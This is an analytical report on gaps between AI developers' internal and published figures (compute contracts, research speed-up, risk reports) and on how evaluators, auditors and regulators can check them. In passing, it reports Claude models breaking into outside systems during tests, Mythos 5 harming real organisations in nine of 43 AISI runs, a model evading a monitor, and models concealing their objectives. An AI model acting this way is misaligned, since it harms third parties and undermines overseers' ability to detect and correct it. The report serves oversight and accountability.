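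Anthropic also cautioned in the filing that its spending on compute might not lead to more revenue or growth. Like most risk factors, this is an obvious possibility stated without a probability.

### What other companies' filings reveal

Outsiders first learned the terms of some of Anthropic's contracts from its suppliers. For example, SpaceX's IPO filing in late May showed that Anthropic had agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). By the time Anthropic made its own public filing five months later, the two companies had signed further deals and the expected monthly payment had grown to about $3.1 billion. An estimate of Anthropic's compute made that autumn from SpaceX's filing would have been far too low.

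SpaceX also trains models that compete with Claude. By disclosing the contract, it tells investors how much money it expects from renting out capacity, which is different from how much compute it will use for its own models. If Anthropic cancels, SpaceX loses revenue but gets back chips it could use for training.

Smaller suppliers' filings can be informative. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists a July filing in which the data-centre company TeraWulf recorded a twenty-year lease of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky, with delivery in 2027 and 2028. An investor can compare those dates with Anthropic's plans. The much larger deals with Google and Amazon appear in those companies' filings only as part of bigger totals. At the end of September, Amazon's cloud business had a backlog of roughly $578 billion in work ordered but not yet delivered. Anthropic's minimum commitment equals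 about 19% of that backlog.

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon also give investors guidance on capital spending, the money they expect to spend on data centres, chips and other long-lived assets. They have been listed for years, so the safe harbour can protect this guidance. It usually covers the current or next financial year, a much shorter period than Anthropic's contracts cover, and the companies can revise it every quarter as deliveries, prices or plans change.

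Unlike a contract, which is a commitment, guidance on capital spending is a forecast, but of spending rather than AI capability. Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses, and a cloud company's data centres serve outside customers as well as its own researchers. Lower spending also doesn't necessarily mean that a company expects less from AI. Sean links Microsoft's failure to reach $50 billion of capital spending to the late arrival of rented chips. Supply caused that shortfall, so an investor who read it as a sign of weaker demand would have been wrong.

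### What an investor can infer

Investors can roughly estimate Anthropic's future compute from its spending commitments, which average $117 billion a year from late 2027 to 2030. At the price Dylan Patel gives, $10 billion to $15 billion a year for a gigawatt, that would pay for about 8 to 12 gigawatts. Anthropic could get more by signing new contracts, or less if it cancels existing ones or prices rise.

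Inferring capability from that compute is much harder. Investors don't know how much of it Anthropic will use for training, and algorithms also improve. Ho and colleagues estimate that doubling a model's training compute adds about 0.12 units to its ability score. The best models recently gained 0.55 units a year, so a doubling adds only as much as about two and a half months of progress at that rate. More compute also allows more experiments, which can lead to better algorithms, so the full effect of a doubling is probably larger. But an investor who knew Anthropic's exact 2028 chip supply would still be very uncertain about how capable its models would be.

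Revenue per dollar of compute is better evidence about the models Anthropic already sells. Rising revenue suggests that customers find them useful, but the ratio also depends on prices and the terms of compute contracts. Price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue growth by about $600 million. The cost of short-term compute also lowered the ratio that quarter, so the drop doesn't prove that Claude had become less competitive.

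Investors should also read a prospectus's business description and risk factors together, because the company uses the description to attract buyers and the risk factors to protect itself if those buyers lose money.

Nobody can infer a date for a particular AI capability from Anthropic's share price. At $1.5 trillion, the company was worth about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so buyers clearly expected a lot of growth. But that was their forecast, not the company's, and the price also reflects interest rates, competition, regulation and the supply of shares.

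Investors could learn much more if Anthropic published a few figures that it already has or could estimate: how it expects to split compute between research and customers, how much training compute its next model will use, and how accurate its past capability forecasts were. The first two would also help its rivals. Its forecasting record would reveal much less to them, especially for models already released, and would help investors judge whether its orders for 2028 are based on good forecasting.

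## Where do internal and published figures differ, and who can check them?

A developer's published figures often differ from the ones its staff use, usually for an ordinary reason such as an old date or a different definition. Outsiders normally see only the published figures, so they can't easily tell whether a difference has an ordinary cause or is misleading.

### Innocent, selective and false

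Some differences would exist even at a perfectly open company.

- The figures can have different dates. Anthropic's October prospectus left out its third-quarter results, and some people accused the company of hiding them. Mowshowitz replied that the quarter had ended only 26 days earlier, too recently for figures of the standard a prospectus needs. Anthropic added them a week later.
- They can measure different things. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, according to Brinsa. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both could be right, because a researcher who works 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish.
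- They can cover different ground. In July Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems during tests, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million found nothing else as serious.
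- One figure can be rounded or preliminary. In June, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* put the company's first-quarter revenue at $4.8 billion, based on press reports. The prospectus later gave $4.7 billion.
- One figure can leave out a newer model. Anthropic's August risk report covers its models as of 15 July, when the strongest was Model 2, which customers couldn't use. Scores for its public models were accurate but didn't show how far the company had got.

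Journalists can introduce differences too. METR's estimate of a doubled pace applies to well-specified tasks, but the Associated Press story *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) opens by reporting that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

Selective disclosure is more serious. Everything the developer publishes is true, but it leaves out something that would have changed a reader's conclusion. The developer may still have a good reason for the omission. One useful test is whether it would have withheld the same kind of information if that information had been flattering. A company fails this test if it publishes its monitoring successes but keeps its failures secret for security reasons.

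A false statement contradicts facts the developer had at the time, though it can be an honest mistake. METR found that Anthropic, in its February risk report, had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. METR thought it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion of very low risk on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

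### How long models stay inside

For three leading models of 2026, the public record gives a minimum time between internal use and release or announcement.

| Model | Known internal use | What the public got | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | At least six weeks before the announcement | Announcement in April | At least six weeks |
| Model 2 (Anthropic) | By 15 July | Disclosure in August, with no plan to release it | No end date |
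| Astra (OpenAI) | By 7 August | Release on 3 September | At least 27 days |

The true delays may be much longer, because none of these dates marks when staff began using the model. According to Brinsa, METR obtained from Anthropic the date each model became available to most employees, which is a better starting point. Outsiders could use those dates to put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

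If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 30% in six weeks, which is small compared with the measurement error for any one model. But progress can come in steps, and someone who extrapolated from public models just before Mythos Preview would have missed a large step.

Under the scheme above, the delay is innocent unless the developer presents its public model as its best. Anthropic's pause in releasing new advanced models will lengthen the delay if development continues.

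### Google's report and its chief's remarks

In October, Google DeepMind reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research and development. In an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

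Both can be true because the October finding compares the pace of progress with the past, while Kavukcuoglu's remark compares it with what the lab would have achieved without AI. Google's capability index had been rising by about 0.1 points a month. If it would have slowed to 0.07 without AI because the easy improvements had run out, AI would account for 30% of recent progress even though the index had not sped up. Anthropic made the same distinction in July, when it decided that a steady pace wouldn't count towards its threshold for automated research.

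The definitions and dates differ as well. The News International describes recursive self-improvement as AI helping scientists to design, train and debug its successors, which any lab that uses AI to write code is already doing. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, so Kavukcuoglu may have had newer results in mind than the report covered. Frequent launches don't necessarily mean faster progress, though.

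Google's safety report gives the exact wording of its finding, while "major factor" is a news outlet's paraphrase of an interview. Nothing public shows that either statement is false, but each suits its audience. A safety report is more reassuring if AI isn't speeding up research, while investors in a company that plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year would prefer to hear that it is. Google could settle the question by publishing its estimate of how fast it would be improving without AI.

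### What Anthropic left out of its August report

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) provides the clearest documented case of selective disclosure. The METR researchers read the internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They thought Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training contributed much less to the low risk. They also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

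They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A reader of only the public version could have reached the same conclusion about the overall risk but trusted the monitoring too much. Weak monitoring becomes more dangerous as later models become more capable.

Outsiders know that the examples changed METR's view but don't know what they contained. Anthropic had a plausible reason to keep them secret, since an account of how a model got past a monitor could help people or other models do the same. It could still have warned readers that the withheld examples weakened its case. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact METR's review and, to its credit, did neither, though METR made small changes to wording and method in response to Anthropic's comments.

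The public report also left out some of Anthropic's uncertainty about how much AI speeds up research. In it, Anthropic put the speed-up at less than twofold. In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

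The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, so it wasn't false. But 1.97 is only 1.5% below 2, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of research speed. Anthropic's threshold for automated research also uses a factor of two, so the omitted doubt was the most informative part of the passage. Readers who knew about that doubt in August would have been less surprised in November, when Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

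### Extinction as a risk factor

*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic acknowledged that this concern exists even "within our organization". It also wrote that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, which might make it less able to measure their alignment, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

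The filing's warning about humanity includes no probability, although Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The phrase "within our organization" also understates recent events. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that, weeks before the filing, an Anthropic researcher quit and warned that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the odds of extinction above 10%.

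Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary problem. He thinks the company wanted to sound normal, so it played down both the danger and what it would give up for safety. Nolan thought the filing's risk disclosures might be the wildest any company had made before a share sale. Both have a point, because Nolan is comparing the filing with other companies' prospectuses and Mowshowitz is comparing it with what Anthropic usually says about risk.

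This case is mostly a difference of emphasis. Amodei's number is a personal estimate about AI from every developer, while a prospectus covers risks to one company's shares and doesn't legally have to give probabilities for them. Anyone can look up his estimate, so Anthropic hid little by leaving it out. Still, an investor who relied on the prospectus alone would be much less alarmed than one who had also listened to Amodei.

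Readers can check part of this themselves. Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a confidential draft on 1 June, almost five months before its public filing. A company has to publish such drafts before presenting the offer to investors, so anyone can compare the wording of the June draft with that of the October filing. The SEC can also publish its staff's questions and Anthropic's answers from mid-December, 20 business days after the registration took effect.

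### OpenAI's $1.4 trillion and $600 billion

In autumn 2025 Altman said publicly that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion for computing over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was privately telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030.

The $1.4 trillion and $600 billion figures cover different periods, so they could both describe the same plan. A growing company would spend more in the later years, and OpenAI would reach both totals if it spent an average of $120 billion a year from 2026 to 2030 and $267 billion a year from 2031 to 2033. The $600 billion figure looks like a cut of almost a third only if the $1.4 trillion is spread evenly over the eight years, at $175 billion a year, which would come to $875 billion by the end of 2030.

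The two numbers are therefore compatible, though OpenAI may also have scaled back its plans. CNBC presented the lower figure as a reset of expectations. OpenAI could also have counted options or non-binding agreements in the first total and only expected payments in the second. Until its prospectus becomes public, outsiders have no table of obligations to check these explanations against. The $1.4 trillion is certainly not a forecast of spending by 2030.

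### Why developers keep figures back

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding information relevant to safety. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

Security is a strong reason to withhold details of how a company catches misuse, but a weaker reason to withhold its general practices. Charnock and colleagues distinguish training that shapes a model's behaviour from safeguards that catch particular violations, and argue that describing the training will rarely reveal a weakness.

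Competitive reasons for withholding figures are harder to assess. Anthropic said its heavy redactions to METR's November assessment of research speed were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the material METR couldn't describe publicly included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the withheld details could show other labs how to go faster.

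If McCandlish is right, the secrecy also benefits the public, because a faster race leaves everyone less time to prepare. But almost any evidence about why a lab is speeding up would also interest its rivals. Unless the company accepts some limit on this argument, it could use it to withhold nearly everything an outside forecaster would want.

Companies also have legal reasons to be careful about what they announce, including the risk of lawsuits over missed forecasts and the rules on announcements before a share sale. Anthropic published its June notice under an SEC rule that limits such notices to a few basic facts, and did not give a price or a number of shares.

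Differences between internal and published figures hurt outsiders who have to plan. Suppose a hospital needs eight weeks to secure its systems against a new hacking model, and criminals get a comparable model ten weeks after the developer's staff start using theirs. If the developer announces the model on the first day, the hospital can finish two weeks before the criminals get theirs. If the developer waits six weeks, the hospital is exposed for four weeks. An electricity company has the opposite problem when a developer announces more than it ends up building. If the company builds power lines for the developer's largest announced plan and the developer buys half as much power, other customers may have to pay for the unused lines.

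### Counting chips from outside

Outsiders have several ways to check a developer's figures, and each reveals something different.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses | Needs the developer's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, permits and filings | Size and timing of data centres | What the chips are doing | No |
| Outside tests | A model's abilities and behaviour | The company's plans and later models | Usually, before release |
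| Evaluators inside the company | Internal data and staff opinions | Whatever the company excludes | Yes |
| Audits | Accounts, or compliance with set rules | Anything outside the audit's scope | Depends on law or contract |
| Whistleblowers | What they see in their own jobs | The rest of the company | No |
| Government investigations | Documents and testimony | What investigators don't know to ask for | No |

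Epoch AI estimates the capacity of large data centres from satellite images, building permits and company statements. Cooling equipment is especially useful for these estimates because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. A site with enough cooling for 500 megawatts can't run much more than that for long. Anthropic's SpaceX contract covers about 220,000 chips and 300 megawatts. At that ratio, 500 megawatts would power roughly 370,000 chips.

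This method is a good check on claims about compute capacity because a developer can't hide a building. It can show that a site is months behind schedule, or that construction hasn't started on an announced one-gigawatt data center. It is much worse at showing how a company uses its chips. A satellite image would not have shown OpenAI cutting the chips allotted to Astra-class work by more than half in a week. Estimates of the compute used to train one model are therefore less certain than estimates of a site's size.

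### Outside tests and evaluators

A test can reveal behaviour that a developer hasn't reported. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

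That is 21% of runs, but the sample is small, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and the usual cyber safeguards were off, so the figure doesn't estimate how often customers would see such behaviour. The institute published its findings on 4 August, and Anthropic published its analysis 80 days later. Without the institute's report, the public might have learned about the behaviour later or not at all.

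Evaluators working inside a company can examine its records as well as its models, as METR has done at several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR reported that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Evaluators can also test a company's defences. Charnock and colleagues note that one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in a similar exercise. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting live systems, but that METR hasn't verified this.

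Anthropic has improved METR's terms of access. For the October review, METR's staff had only the internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, with work computers and desks. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic can't veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

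METR still depends on Anthropic's cooperation. During the assessment METR published in November, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on the company's records and interviews. One member of METR's team had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

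In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to check it, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges writes that an accountant with comparable social ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. It can't force Anthropic to hand over a document, and it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. But METR still appears independent in its published work, where it has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, disagreed with Anthropic about how close the company was to a threshold, and told the public that most of the best evidence was missing. METR's involvement can also improve a company's own figures. Anthropic discovered the transcripts that contained its fourth break-in while assembling material for METR.

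### Auditors, employees and investigators

A listed company must have its annual accounts audited, but not its benchmark scores or its estimate of how much research is led by AI. Anthropic has brought in the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio as evaluators, and Illinois will require independent safety audits from 2028. An auditor can establish whether a company followed its own rules, but needs much more expertise to judge whether its forecast was reasonable, because a company can follow every rule and still make a forecast that is badly wrong.

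Whistleblowers are most useful for showing what a company knew. Satellite images and outside tests can't prove that managers had a damaging result when they published a reassuring one, but an employee might have an email that does. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers. Still, a whistleblower sees only part of a company and may misunderstand the rest. The researcher who quit Anthropic in September gave the public an insider's opinion of the risk, which is informative but isn't evidence that any published figure was false.

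Government investigators can demand documents that an evaluator would have to request. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was examining possible violations by both companies. The agency reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios later reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

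The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, so it can investigate whether a company's public claims matched its internal evidence. The agency hasn't announced finding a mismatch, and a subpoena alone doesn't show that there was one. Its investigations may deter false statements, but they are slow and mostly confidential, so they won't help anyone who has to decide next month how to prepare for a new model.

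### What developers could disclose about internal models

At a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed what developers should disclose about models they use for privileged work such as AI research. They sorted their proposed disclosures into four categories and weighed the risks of disclosing each.

| Category | Examples | Main risks | How to reduce them |
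|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; their share of the computing used to run models | Rivals learn the company's strategy and speed up | Publish summaries, or tell regulators in confidence |
| Use | Which tasks they do; how long they work without human steering | Reveals working methods; attracts criticism | Publish general descriptions and give trusted outsiders the details |
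| Safeguards | How the company monitors them and tests that monitoring | Helps attackers or misaligned models evade it | Keep details of detection confidential |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how staff report problems | Exposes weak practices | Let outsiders review them confidentially |

They also see a risk that developers would avoid examining their own practices too closely if they had to publish the findings. And a developer could use a rival's weaker rules as an excuse not to improve its own.

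For companies that won't disclose everything, Charnock and colleagues pick four priorities that they think offer large benefits at little cost:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors, and what it plans to do if it sees them
- broadly, how far the abilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones
- what safeguards it applies to internal models
- what share of changes to its systems for training leading models a human expert reviews, and how.

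The comparison of internal and public models would help forecasters most, because it would show roughly how out of date the public scores are. None of the four is a forecast or covers compute. The longer list does include the share of computing that goes to running internal models, but a regulator would also need the total. If the share rises from 20% to 40% while the total doubles, internal use has quadrupled.

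Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report after every significant change in how they use internal models, or every 90 days if that comes sooner. They prefer separate reports to system cards because companies publish system cards only when they release a model, so the cards can miss research that never leads to a release. They also discuss a proposal to require an update whenever something invalidates the company's published argument that its models are safe. A large jump in capability would call for a full report, but a short confirmation might be enough after a quarter with little change. However, the developer would decide what counts as significant, and might be tempted to rush frequent updates.

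They acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify any of this, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later expose them. That seems too optimistic about omissions, which are harder to detect from a written record than false statements are. The weak monitoring examples came to light only because METR read the version that contained them. An evaluator with that access could compare each public report with its internal version and announce whether the missing material would change a reader's conclusions, without revealing the material.
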